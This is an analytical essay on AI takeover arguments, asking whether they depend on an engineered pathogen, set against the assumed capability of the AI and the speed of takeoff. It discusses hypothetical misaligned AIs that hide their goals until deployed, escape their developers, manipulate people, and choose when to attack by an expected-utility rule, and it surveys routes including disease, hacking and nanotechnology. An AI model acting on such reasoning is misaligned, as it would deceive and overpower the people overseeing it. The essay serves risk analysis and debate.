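# How the assumed capability of an AI decides whether a takeover argument depends on a pathogen

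## AI takeover arguments and the place of pathogens in them

An AI takeover is an outcome in which an AI system, or many AI systems acting together, gains lasting control over the world against human wishes. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, according to a survey of the field in the magazine Asterisk. In 1965 the computer scientist I. J. Good described how a machine able to design better machines might far surpass human intelligence. Few people pursued the idea for decades, but it now has its own literature, with contributions from philosophers, computer scientists and the staff of AI companies.

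Many accounts of AI takeover include an engineered pathogen, a disease-causing organism that someone has altered or designed. In these accounts, the AI itself uses the pathogen to kill, weaken or threaten humanity. Readers who first meet the takeover argument in this form can easily assume that it depends on the pathogen, and accept or reject it according to how plausible the biology seems. Whether that is a fair way to judge the argument depends on the pathogen's role in it and on how capable the author assumes the AI is.

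### The argument in four steps

Without any particular story attached, the argument runs like this:

1. Developers build AI systems that are highly capable.
2. Some of these systems have goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Those goals give the systems reason to seek control.
4. The systems seek control and succeed.

Carlsmith (2021) gives a careful version of the takeover argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, because Carlsmith lists the incentives to build power-seeking AI systems and the claim that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe as separate premises. He put the chance that all six hold by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument similarly, into claims about what AI systems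 can do, whether they understand their own situation, whether they seek power, and what would follow if they did.

Carlsmith calls a system highly capable if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems he describes also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people. Such a system could still be poor at many other tasks.

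The conflict of goals arises because developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals down. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the system's answers and the training pushes it towards answers that earn high ratings. Asterisk borrows an example from Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, in which the Catholic Church trains an AI around 1500 and its raters mark the system down for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun. Such training teaches a system to please its raters, which is not quite the same as doing what they would want if they knew everything it knows. Testing may not expose the difference because, as Carlsmith points out, a system with long-term goals of its own would have good reason to behave well until its developers deployed it.

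Many researchers think this part of the argument is weak. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, held that developers could have a system optimise the objectives they set for it while it runs, and that this would guarantee that they could steer it. Asterisk rejects the guarantee but grants that a decent share of researchers at the large laboratories expect existing methods to be roughly good enough. If those researchers are right, the argument fails at its second step, and the question of how an AI would take over does not arise.

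An AI would have reason to seek control because, whatever an agent is trying to bring about, it will usually do better with more money, more computing power and less interference. Carlsmith compares losing control of an AI to a nuclear accident. Contamination from the accident is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleaners, while an AI that people had lost control of might resist intelligently.

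Carlsmith is much less certain that a takeover attempt would succeed than many people who share his worry. Success depends on the world's defences as well as the AI's capability, and a world with such systems would probably have much better means of detecting and containing them, including other AI systems. He expects "warning shots", early attempts by weaker systems that people notice and stop, though he doubts that warnings alone would be enough, citing climate change as a discouraging precedent. He is also wary of the popular argument that a cleverer AI would control our fate as we control that of chimpanzees, because chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. The lowest capability at which an AI could take over, given the world's defences, can be called the takeover threshold.

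### Where the pathogen comes in

A pathogen enters the argument only at the fourth step. The earlier claims, about capability, goals and motive, involve no weapon or plan. Proof that an engineered disease could never bring down humanity would rule out one way for an AI to take over, but developers would still be building capable systems. Some of those systems might still have goals that conflict with ours, and they would still have reason to seek control.

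How much a pathogen matters to a takeover argument depends on what else the AI could do, and most general statements of the argument name many other means. Carlsmith lists eleven factors that bear on an AI's bid for power, including hacking, money, computing power, human labour and social influence. Biological weapons appear under the last factor on his list, "destructive capacity", alongside chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, mass surveillance and attacks on food and water supplies. He adds that an AI might gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Asterisk describes a conquest with "advanced weapons or plagues" and three quieter stories, in which AIs help one nation crush its rivals in return for power afterwards, buy up nearly all land and capital, or manipulate people on a large scale. It does not commit to any of them.

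Lists like these name alternatives without showing that they would work, especially for an AI of modest ability. Ten of Carlsmith's eleven factors might only help the AI prepare, leaving one that could complete a takeover. In that case a pathogen could be a load-bearing step, meaning that without it the conclusion would fail or become much less likely. Or the AI might have so many ways to win that the pathogen is only an illustration.

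An AI using a pathogen for its own ends is a different danger from a person using AI to make one, and the takeover argument concerns only the first.

### Levels of capability

Much of the disagreement over takeover methods comes from different assumptions about how capable the AI is. Three levels of capability are enough to sort most of it.

Near-human AI is about as able as skilled people, though it may be faster and run in many copies. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED AI) is at least as good as the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, starts from close to this level on the Dwarkesh Podcast when he discusses whether AI research would become self-reinforcing once AIs roughly matched top human experts. Vastly superhuman AI, or superintelligence, exceeds the best humans by so much that they cannot foresee its methods. Good had this level in mind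 in 1965, as does the philosopher Nick Bostrom when he describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that plans better than any human could, hacks software across the world and invents weapons that overpower human armies.

The gaps between these levels are easy to underestimate. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "arbitrarily capable", and notes that an AI that outperforms every individual expert does not necessarily outperform the best human organisations equipped with the best technology. A government or a large company can do many things that no genius can do alone.

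The same consideration also works in the AI's favour, however, because AIs can form organisations too. This is the main reason "human-level" is such a loose label. The best-known treatment is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 Cold Takes essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy. He grants for the sake of argument that AIs will never be much cleverer than people, and imagines one that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so on the estimates he uses, whoever trained the first one could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. Karnofsky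 concludes that if a population on this scale coordinated against humanity, its members would not need to be geniuses.

One reply, the forum post *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within a year, or find broad use for them outside certain sectors. Its author, a self-described non-specialist, still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and does not think it requires that many workers.

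Speed is a separate advantage. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that developers will be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that someone who does everything ten times faster gets more valuable work done per hour than ten people at normal speed. But Amodei notes that a faster AI still has to wait for software and the physical world to respond. Some kinds of science also need laboratories, workers and experiments, which faster thinking doesn't speed up to the same degree.

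The AI systems of late 2026 are not near-human across the board, but they are strong where a machine can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, with humans still central to the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

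### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the rise from near-human to vastly superhuman AI. A slow takeoff lasts years, which gives others time to adapt. A fast one lasts months or less and ends before most institutions have reacted. Carlsmith distinguishes speed from several things that people tend to associate with it. A fast takeoff can continue earlier trends, and it need not leave any one company or system far ahead of the rest. He assumes neither a fast takeoff nor a runaway leader, and thinks serious risk can arise without either.

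People who worry about AI takeover are deeply divided over how AI capability will grow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a critical point past which an AI rapidly amplifies its own intelligence. On that view, people would not notice their mistakes until the systems were vastly superhuman, and would get no second try. Researchers around Open Philanthropy expect a more continuous rise, even if it is quick, so they think lessons from today's systems may carry over to much stronger ones. They also think AIs could take over without ever becoming cleverer than people, if they were numerous, fast and built into every part of the economy.

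Early evidence on how fast AI capabilities are rising is mixed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR studied research at Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR found that benchmark scores for the company's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

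Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, tried to work out what a doubling implies. Capability is the product of computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments count equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so that speedup takes four to nine times as much labour. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she arrives at a rough figure of ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelve times. She writes that if the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

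Naam reads the record differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data on how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that it handles far shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Cotra starts from a benchmark index at one company, while Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released the kind he needs. Benchmark progress could also double while the systems kept failing at long, messy projects. According to a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, but that the pace could by default increase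 further.

Takeoff speed matters to the pathogen's role in a takeover argument because it determines how long the world has AI at each level of capability. If capabilities take years to rise, the first systems to attempt a takeover may be near-human ones with few good options, facing people who have had time to prepare. If the rise takes weeks, the first serious attempt may come from an AI that uses methods nobody has anticipated. In either case, one can test whether the argument depends on a pathogen by supposing that the pathogen were impossible and asking whether the conclusion would still follow.

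## How to tell a load-bearing step from an illustration

### The removal test

An AI that could not use a pathogen would not carry on with the same plan minus one step. It would look for another plan, and a fair test of whether a takeover argument depends on the pathogen has to allow for that. The test goes like this:

1. Take an author's assumptions about the AI and the world, and estimate the probability of takeover.
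2. Suppose that engineered diseases do not work, and change nothing else.
3. Let the AI switch to its next-best route, which is substitution.
4. Estimate the probability of takeover again.

The pathogen is a load-bearing step if the probability falls a long way, and an illustration if the probability hardly changes. An illustration could be replaced with a different example. Many cases will fall in between, so giving the two probabilities is more informative than labeling the step "load-bearing" or "not load-bearing".

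The instruction to change nothing else is easy to break. People doubt the pathogen route for two reasons. Some think no disease could do what the story requires, however clever its designer. If they are right, the story loses its pathogen but the AI is as capable as before. Others think the AI would not be clever enough to design such a disease or to hide the work. If they are right, the AI's other routes get worse too, so rejecting a takeover story for this reason does not show that it depends on biology.

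### Stories and general arguments

A step can be essential to a story but unimportant to the argument the story illustrates. Each event in a story sets up the next, so if the AI's disease fails partway through, the rest of the plot makes no sense. The general argument is only that some plan would probably succeed. Scenario writers often acknowledge this. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes his story as a sample from the most devastating futures, not a prediction.

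Each detail added to a story makes it less likely to be true, because every detail has to hold. A plan with five independent steps that each have a 70% chance of working has only about a 17% chance of succeeding. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, grants that critics are right to object when AI risk is presented as one specific scenario with many burdensome details. He replies that the real claim has the form "A or B or C", any one of which would be bad enough.

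Defenders of the argument can abuse this reply by answering every objection to a particular route with the claim that the AI would find another way. No evidence could then count against the argument. The removal test partly guards against this, because it requires them to say how likely the other ways are.

### Sotala's disjunctive scenarios

The post summarises Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, a chapter in a 2018 collection on AI safety. He wrote it to answer a common way of dismissing AI risk, which is to reject one premise of a scenario and then discard the whole analysis. He suggests laying out the different ways a catastrophe could happen, to see whether the argument depends on premises that are easy to reject.

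He builds on a model by Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They borrowed the fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to analyse accidents in places such as nuclear power plants. The accident is at the top, and branches below it show what could cause it. An AND gate means that all the conditions beneath it must hold, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. Near the top of their tree are six conditions that must all hold:

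- superintelligence is possible
- somebody builds an AI that can improve itself into one
- efforts to contain it fail
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself
- nothing deters it

None of the six is a weapon. Barrett and Baum did not assign probabilities to any of them because they thought many of the values were too uncertain.

Sotala mostly expands the part of the tree about what the AI can do. Earlier writers usually assumed that a dangerous AI would have a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. Sotala thinks an argument for catastrophe doesn't need so strong an assumption, because an AI could cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world, for example by destroying both civilisation and itself. He adds a lower level, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough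 to put human society at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people. He considers this level much more likely than the decisive one.

A takeover needs something close to a decisive advantage, since it means lasting control. But Sotala thinks that an AI with only a major advantage might cause so much disorder that institutions stop working properly, and that a more capable AI might then take control even if people had shut down the first one.

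To reach either level, an AI needs what Sotala calls crucial capabilities, not superintelligence in every field. He discusses biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and allows that there are others. How capable the AI must be depends on the defences it faces, so a biological attack takes more skill when the world is better defended against disease. It also depends on the AI's goals. An AI that valued the people now alive would have to take over by gentler means, which might require more sophisticated abilities than mass destruction does.

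The takeover threshold therefore depends on which routes are open. Closing the easiest route raises the threshold to whatever the next-easiest one requires. If a pathogen is by far the easiest route, removing it might raise the threshold a great deal and add years before an AI reaches it. If several routes become possible at about the same capability, removing the pathogen will hardly raise the threshold.

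In Sotala's scheme, biological warfare is only one of several crucial capabilities, and crucial capabilities are only one of four sources of AI power. The other three sources are a single AI that leaps ahead, a population of AIs that trade with each other and outgrow the human economy, and a gradual handover of decisions by people who find AI useful. None of Sotala's four sample scenarios includes a disease. In one, Google follows the advice of a strategy AI that quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects, until Google is the dominant world power and the AI is effectively in control.

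Sotala's scheme, like Carlsmith's list of factors, does not show how likely any of the routes is to work. Seven years later, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed as open questions what level of intelligence a decisive advantage requires and whether there are non-violent ways to get one. It was discussing a government project to build superintelligence, but the same questions apply to a rogue AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a very advanced AI might beat rivals with today's systems but have no decisive advantage over rivals only slightly behind it. Any estimate of a route's chances therefore has to include who else has AI and how good theirs is.

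### Four jobs for a pathogen

Before applying the removal test to a story, one has to know what the pathogen does in it. There are four possibilities:

- **Gaining control.** The disease cripples the governments and organisations that could have stopped the AI, and the AI takes charge of what remains.
- **Making threats.** The AI need not release anything. It uses the prospect of a disease to extract resources or obedience. Sotala points out that extortion of this kind might pay even for an AI that could not win an open conflict.
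- **Removing opponents.** The AI already has some power, perhaps through robots or human allies, and uses the disease against people who might take that power away. It might strike first because it expects them to attack.
- **Killing people after control is won.** Nobody can stop the AI any more. People die because it wants them gone, or because it wants the land and materials that they live on.

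Killing people after an AI has won control doesn't affect whether the takeover happens. Barrett and Baum likewise treat gaining a decisive advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. A takeover story can end with an engineered disease killing everyone and still not depend on the disease, if the AI had already won by persuasion or with robots. Removing the disease would change how people die, and possibly how many. Somebody who cares mainly about extinction should apply the removal test to the probability of extinction instead, and may get a different answer.

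A pathogen used to kill opponents is harder to classify. If the opponents could still have removed the AI from power, it did not yet have lasting control, and the pathogen helped it take over. If they were scattered survivors with no prospect of winning, the killing came after the takeover. It helps to find the point in the story after which people could no longer have won, because a pathogen that appears only after that point is not a load-bearing step in the takeover.

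A pathogen is probably easiest to replace when the AI uses it to make threats, since an AI that could control weapons or shut down power grids could threaten with those instead. Threatening with a pathogen also has a weakness common to indiscriminate weapons. Sotala notes that an attacker can aim a gun at particular people, whereas a pandemic endangers everybody. An AI that depends on the human economy would suffer from the damage too, so people who knew this might not believe the threat. Even a threat that people believe may not be enough for a takeover. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that domination can be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of it, because the dominant party may also need to be safe from future attacks.

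### Two simple models

An AI might have several routes to takeover, with probabilities of success p1, p2 and so on. There are two simple ways to combine these probabilities.

If the AI can try every route, and failure on one has nothing to do with failure on another, it fails overall only if every route fails. The risk is then

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

If the AI gets only one attempt, it picks the route with the best chance, and the risk is simply the largest p.

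The table applies both models to a near-human AI and to a vastly superhuman one. Its probabilities are invented to show how the arithmetic works, whereas the published figures for takeover risk as a whole are actual estimates.

| | Near-human AI | Vastly superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Politics | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Robots | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| **Independent routes:** risk with pathogen | 14.4% | 99.94% |
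| Risk without pathogen | 4.9% | 99.4% |
| **Best route only:** risk with pathogen | 10% | 90% |
| Risk without pathogen | 3% | 90% |

For the near-human AI with independent routes, the probability that every route fails is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.856, which leaves a risk of 14.4%. Without the pathogen, the risk is 4.9%, about a third as high. In the best-route model, removing the pathogen lowers the risk from 10% to 3%. On these numbers, the argument depends mostly, but not entirely, on the pathogen.

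For the vastly superhuman AI, removing the pathogen makes almost no difference if the routes are independent, and none if the AI picks its best route, because "anything else" is just as good. This is true even though the pathogen is nine times as likely to succeed as it was for the near-human AI. When routes are independent, removing one lowers the risk by its probability of success multiplied by the probability that all the others fail. For the near-human AI, that is 0.10 × 0.951, or 9.5 percentage points. For the vastly superhuman one, it is 0.90 × 0.006, or about half a point.

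The result is sensitive to the "anything else" row, which is also the one people know least about. If a near-human AI had a 10% chance of winning by some unlisted method, rather than 1%, removing the pathogen would lower the risk from 22% to 14% with independent routes and would not lower it at all in the best-route model. Two people could agree about all the biology and still disagree about whether the pathogen is essential, because one of them thinks an unlisted method is more likely to work than the other does.

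### Where the models mislead

Real routes are not independent, because they share causes of failure. An AI must be free to act before it can take any of them. Sotala lists several ways it might become free, including escape, deliberate release by people who trust it or want to profit from it, and an arrangement in which people are formally in charge but follow its advice. If its developers catch it before then, every route fails. Suppose the table applies only to an AI that gets free, and that this happens half the time. The risk from the vastly superhuman AI then drops from 99.94% to about 50%, a far bigger change than removing the pathogen made.

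The best-route model also gives the risk from an AI that tries every route if all the routes would succeed in the same circumstances, such as when human defences turn out to be weak. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together but aren't perfectly linked, the risk should lie between the two models' results. For the near-human AI, that is between 10% and 14.4% with the pathogen and between 3% and 4.9% without it.

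Success on one route can also make another easier. Sotala gives the examples of an AI that uses its skill at manipulating people to recruit helpers with skills it lacks, and one that finds material for blackmail by hacking. Removing the pathogen may therefore change the other rows of the table, so crossing out its row and leaving the rest alone gives only a first approximation. The political route would be less likely to succeed if politicians had been giving way because of a biological threat, but it might become more likely to succeed if the AI now put all its effort into politics. Raising that route's probability from 0.03 to 0.05 would increase the near-human risk without the pathogen from 4.9% to 6.9%.

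Both models also take for granted that the AI makes its attempt. Sotala describes a simple rule, which he takes from Shulman, for when a rational AI would turn against people. It attacks if

P × U(success) + (1 − P) × U(failure) > U(cooperation)

where P is its chance of success and U is how much it values each outcome. Say that it values success at 1, failure at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.05. It then attacks only if its chance is above 5%. A near-human AI with a 10% pathogen route would attack. If the pathogen were impossible, its best chance would be 3%, and it would not attack at all, so the immediate risk would fall to zero rather than to 3%.

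But an AI that "cooperates" may only be biding its time. If it keeps its goals while its abilities grow, it could attack later with a much better chance of success, and removing the pathogen would only have delayed the takeover. An author who runs the removal test should therefore say which period the probabilities cover, because the chance that one particular AI takes over this year can fall to almost nothing while the chance that some AI eventually does stays much the same.

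An AI may attack early because it expects people to shut it down or replace it with a more capable system that does not share its goals. Sotala stresses the pressure from rival AIs. If two AIs could each win given enough time to prepare, each has reason to worry that the other will move first, so each may act while its own chances are still slim. In his scenario of "desperate AIs", many fairly weak systems rebel despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In the rule, a rival lowers the value of cooperation. If that value is 0.02 rather than 0.05, the near-human AI attacks even with the 3% chance it has without the pathogen.

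## Vastly superhuman AI: why the pathogen is treated as one example among many

In the table above, whether the pathogen mattered depended largely on the "anything else" row. People who imagine a vastly superhuman AI put a high number in that row because they expect such an AI to find ways to win that nobody has listed. They may still describe a pathogen, or something stranger, but only to make the danger easier to picture.

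### The argument

Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A vastly superhuman AI plans, invents and persuades far better than any person or organisation.
2. The world contains many routes to control, and people know only some of them.
3. Closing one route leaves the others open.
4. Such an AI would therefore probably win, whether or not any particular route works.

The best-known version is in Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), which claims that a sufficiently powerful mind with even a modest channel to the outside world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. One reason he gives is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all human knowledge of the game after about a day. He infers that human ability will not be a ceiling for AI in general. The forum post *The basic reasons I expect AGI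 ruin* adds that an AI able to do science would probably outperform people vastly at once or very soon afterwards. The four steps do not need this claim about timing, since they start from an AI that is already vastly superhuman.

The copy of *AGI Ruin* on the website of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, lists several kinds of system that would be smart enough to be deadly. Some could build microscopic machinery, with or without permission. Another could break into enough computers to create something smarter than itself. Another could manipulate people as if they were machines, given any two-way contact with them. The last two require no new weapon. A later introduction to the same copy adds that an AI with goals that conflict with ours would hide them until it was nearly certain of victory from its first open move. If so, people might learn which routes were available only when the AI used one.

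Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an earlier scenario of the same kind. An AI becomes good at improving itself, grows more capable in many fields, prepares in secret, and then acts openly once it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom suggests it might use weapons built by tiny hidden factories, but adds that a machine so good at research could probably devise something more effective. He warns that any concrete scenario people write can at best give a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

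### The nanotechnology story as a lower bound

Yudkowsky offers his own story on the same terms. The AI gets online and persuades or pays someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to do a small piece of physical work. The result is a primitive microscopic factory, which builds better machines. These copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world, enter human bodies and kill everyone at the same moment. The machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria", serve the same purpose in his story as an engineered pathogen does in others.

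A lower bound works like this. If a person can describe a method that would succeed, an AI that plans better than that person can do at least as well, by using the same method or a better one. In symbols,

P(the AI wins) ≥ P(the described method would work and the AI could carry it out)

The lower bound is not very useful unless the right-hand side is high. If nobody can build the machines, the bound drops to zero. The AI could still win, but the example would no longer support that conclusion. The only support left would be the general argument that a cleverer opponent would win.

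In his 2022 text, Yudkowsky presents nanotechnology as an example, but he also writes that detailed analysis has established lower bounds on what is physically attainable, and that these bounds "are sufficient to carry the point". In an older version of the story, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, he says that what comes after molecular nanotechnology hardly matters to people, because anything more advanced is overkill. The final weapon is therefore interchangeable, but nanotechnology is not, because it frees the AI from needing human factories.

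### Predicting the winner without the moves

Chess illustrates the general case. An amateur who plays the world champion can be almost sure of losing without knowing any of the champion's moves in advance. Anyone who could predict every move would be as good as the champion. The amateur might guess one line of attack and find a defence to it, but would still have no reason to feel safer.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, applied the same reasoning in a July 2025 comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), which discusses whether new defences could stop the misaligned AIs in a published scenario from killing everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had examined the AIs' tools one at a time and found that none guaranteed success. Demski replied that if a misaligned superintelligence arises, its method is probably better than any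 specific plan we can devise. Kokotajlo made the related point that defenders who are six months behind could lose because the stronger AI thinks of a strategy they missed.

The comparison with chess gives the argument only limited support. We expect the champion to win because we have seen champions beat amateurs many times, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity for control of the world. Chess players also start with equal forces. A competent amateur with a full set would beat a champion who had only a king and a pawn. An AI begins with no hands, laboratories or army, and it runs on hardware that people own. Defenders of the argument would answer that an AI can acquire these things, whereas a chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces.

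Extra skill also stops helping in some games. Two competent players of noughts and crosses always draw, and a superintelligence could do no better against either one. The real world has far more possible moves than chess, which suggests a lot of room for superior play. But parts of it may be more like noughts and crosses, and a defender needs only to make sure that the contest is decided in those parts. The prediction that the amateur will lose also weakens if the amateur has a chess engine of similar strength to help. Demski's confidence likewise assumes that the best AIs are all on the same side.

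### Materials, experiments and time

Physical constraints could stop an AI from winning despite its intelligence. The most detailed test of this for Yudkowsky's example is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) by titotal, the pseudonym of a computational physicist who simulates matter at the atomic scale. titotal asked how close anyone had come to building such machines.

The idea goes back to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed microscopic factories that would assemble materials molecule by molecule. In the early 2000s a small group called the Nanofactory Collaboration tried to develop one from diamond-like materials. The group planned to finish the first three of four stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. titotal found that all its listed publications were theoretical. One simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface, and the better of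 two versions failed four times out of five. A later paper claimed that the tool worked every time, which titotal found unlikely.

Only one experimental team joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that after ten months on diamond the team had "no more than a few, poorly resolved" images of the surface. The team switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and operated a tiny mechanical switch on it. The project never placed the carbon atoms that its calculations described. titotal guessed that at the current rate of research such factories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that they would arrive by 2010.

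titotal says the main analysis covers only the next decade or so and assumes no intelligence explosion, so it does not directly concern a vastly superhuman AI. Commenters objected that the post was mostly about how hard the problem is for people. titotal replied that the post was never a refutation of AI risk as a whole, and that the problems people have met are relevant to judging whether an AI could solve them quickly.

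That reply is partly convincing, because the Nottingham team was held back by being unable to see what it was doing and by slow sample preparation, not by a shortage of ideas. titotal contrasts this with Go, where a program can play a hundred thousand games a minute. Accurate simulations of molecules can take days or weeks even on supercomputers, and researchers have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI could speed this up with a huge automated laboratory, but it would first have to build the laboratory by ordinary means.

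Yudkowsky's answer is that a smarter mind needs less evidence. He cites a limit from information theory: one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits can therefore pick out one possibility from about a million. People fall far short of this limit, so a much better reasoner could learn far more from the same data. But the limit also weakens his argument, because better reasoning cannot supply the missing bits if nobody has made the measurement that would settle a question and nothing already recorded implies the answer. His argument therefore depends on how much of what an AI would need is already in existing data.

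AlphaFold 2, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is evidence for both sides. Yudkowsky notes that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict protein folding without impossibly large computers, and that he hears this less often now. The problem turned out to have a good shortcut, but AlphaFold 2 learned it from a large public collection of structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. No comparable collection exists for diamond-like machines, because people have barely begun to build them.

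To try to separate thinking from experimenting, one commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, thinking for a billion years. They would have limited computing power for simulations and could run essentially no interesting experiments. The commenter gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing the nanotechnology, and thought a real superintelligence would be more capable. The number is only a guess, but it comes from someone defending the possibility. By the lower-bound formula, a 40% chance leaves the example well short of proof.

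Some limits would apply to any AI, however intelligent, and critics have proposed several. The post *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that nobody can maintain large temperature differences across tiny distances, which rules out some manufacturing methods, and that a machine needing a scarce element could not multiply freely in the open. Another post, *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, disputes the idea that diamond is simply stronger than flesh, since a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some protein materials. These points narrow the range of possible designs, but they do not rule out every machine that could kill people, and living things already copy themselves under the same limits.

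Rough energy calculations are less reliable than they look. A commenter on titotal's post estimated that converting even 1% of the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere into diamond would take thousands of years, using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But the commenter's own figures (10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, 390 kilojoules per mole and 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight) give about six weeks. The carbon dioxide figure is also roughly a thousand times too high, since 10²⁰ moles is closer to the amount of gas in the whole atmosphere. An attack on people would presumably need much less material, as another commenter suggested. So energy doesn't rule out the story, although it would slow down anything on a planetary scale.

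An AI may be able to tolerate simulations that take weeks, or experiments that take months, if it can do the work unnoticed. The delay becomes a serious obstacle if people are likely to catch the AI, or if it expects a rival AI to act first. An AI that found nanotechnology too slow could also choose a route that needs fewer experiments, such as persuasion or hacking. So the limits on laboratory work matter most to the argument if every promising route requires such work.

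### If the examples fail

The dispute over titotal's post soon turned to whether the argument for AI risk had ever needed nanotechnology. One commenter said it had not, and that ordinary biotechnology was a more practical choice for an AI. Another thought engineered bacteria could do the same work. Someone else objected to the change of mechanism. If Alice keeps predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and an engineer shows that the boilers are sound, the ship may still sink. But if Alice now says it will hit a sandbar, her listeners should trust her prediction a little less.

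A defender of Yudkowsky changed the story so that the original warning was about a brilliant saboteur on board, and Alice mentioned the boilers only because people kept asking how he would sink the ship. Showing that the boilers are safe then makes a boiler explosion less likely but doesn't measurably change the chance that the ship sinks. The critic replied that ruling out ten of the clearest methods would surely lower that chance, so ruling out one must lower it a little.

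A calculation with invented numbers shows how both can be nearly right. Suppose that routes to takeover are either plentiful, in which case any named method has a 20% chance of being workable, or scarce, in which case the chance is 2%. Someone who starts out 80% confident that routes are plentiful then learns that one named method is unworkable. The probability of that failure is 0.80 if routes are plentiful and 0.98 if they are scarce, so the odds that they are plentiful fall from 4 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and confidence falls to about 77%. After ten independent failures the odds are 4 × (0.80/0.98)¹⁰, or about 0.53 to 1, and confidence is about 34%. In general, confidence should fall only a little after one failed example but a lot after a long run of them.

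The calculation treats the failures as independent and informative, and they may be neither. Several stories may fail for one shared reason, such as dependence on the same unproven technology, and should then count as roughly one failure. How informative a failure is also depends on its cause. Another comment compared the situation to predicting that a strong player will win from a certain chess position, then trying to demonstrate it by playing the position oneself and losing. The loss is weak evidence about how the strong player would do. Similarly, if a story fails because its human author left a gap in the engineering, a cleverer mind might fill it. A story that fails because physics forbids it would fail for any mind, so it is evidence that routes are scarcer than people thought.

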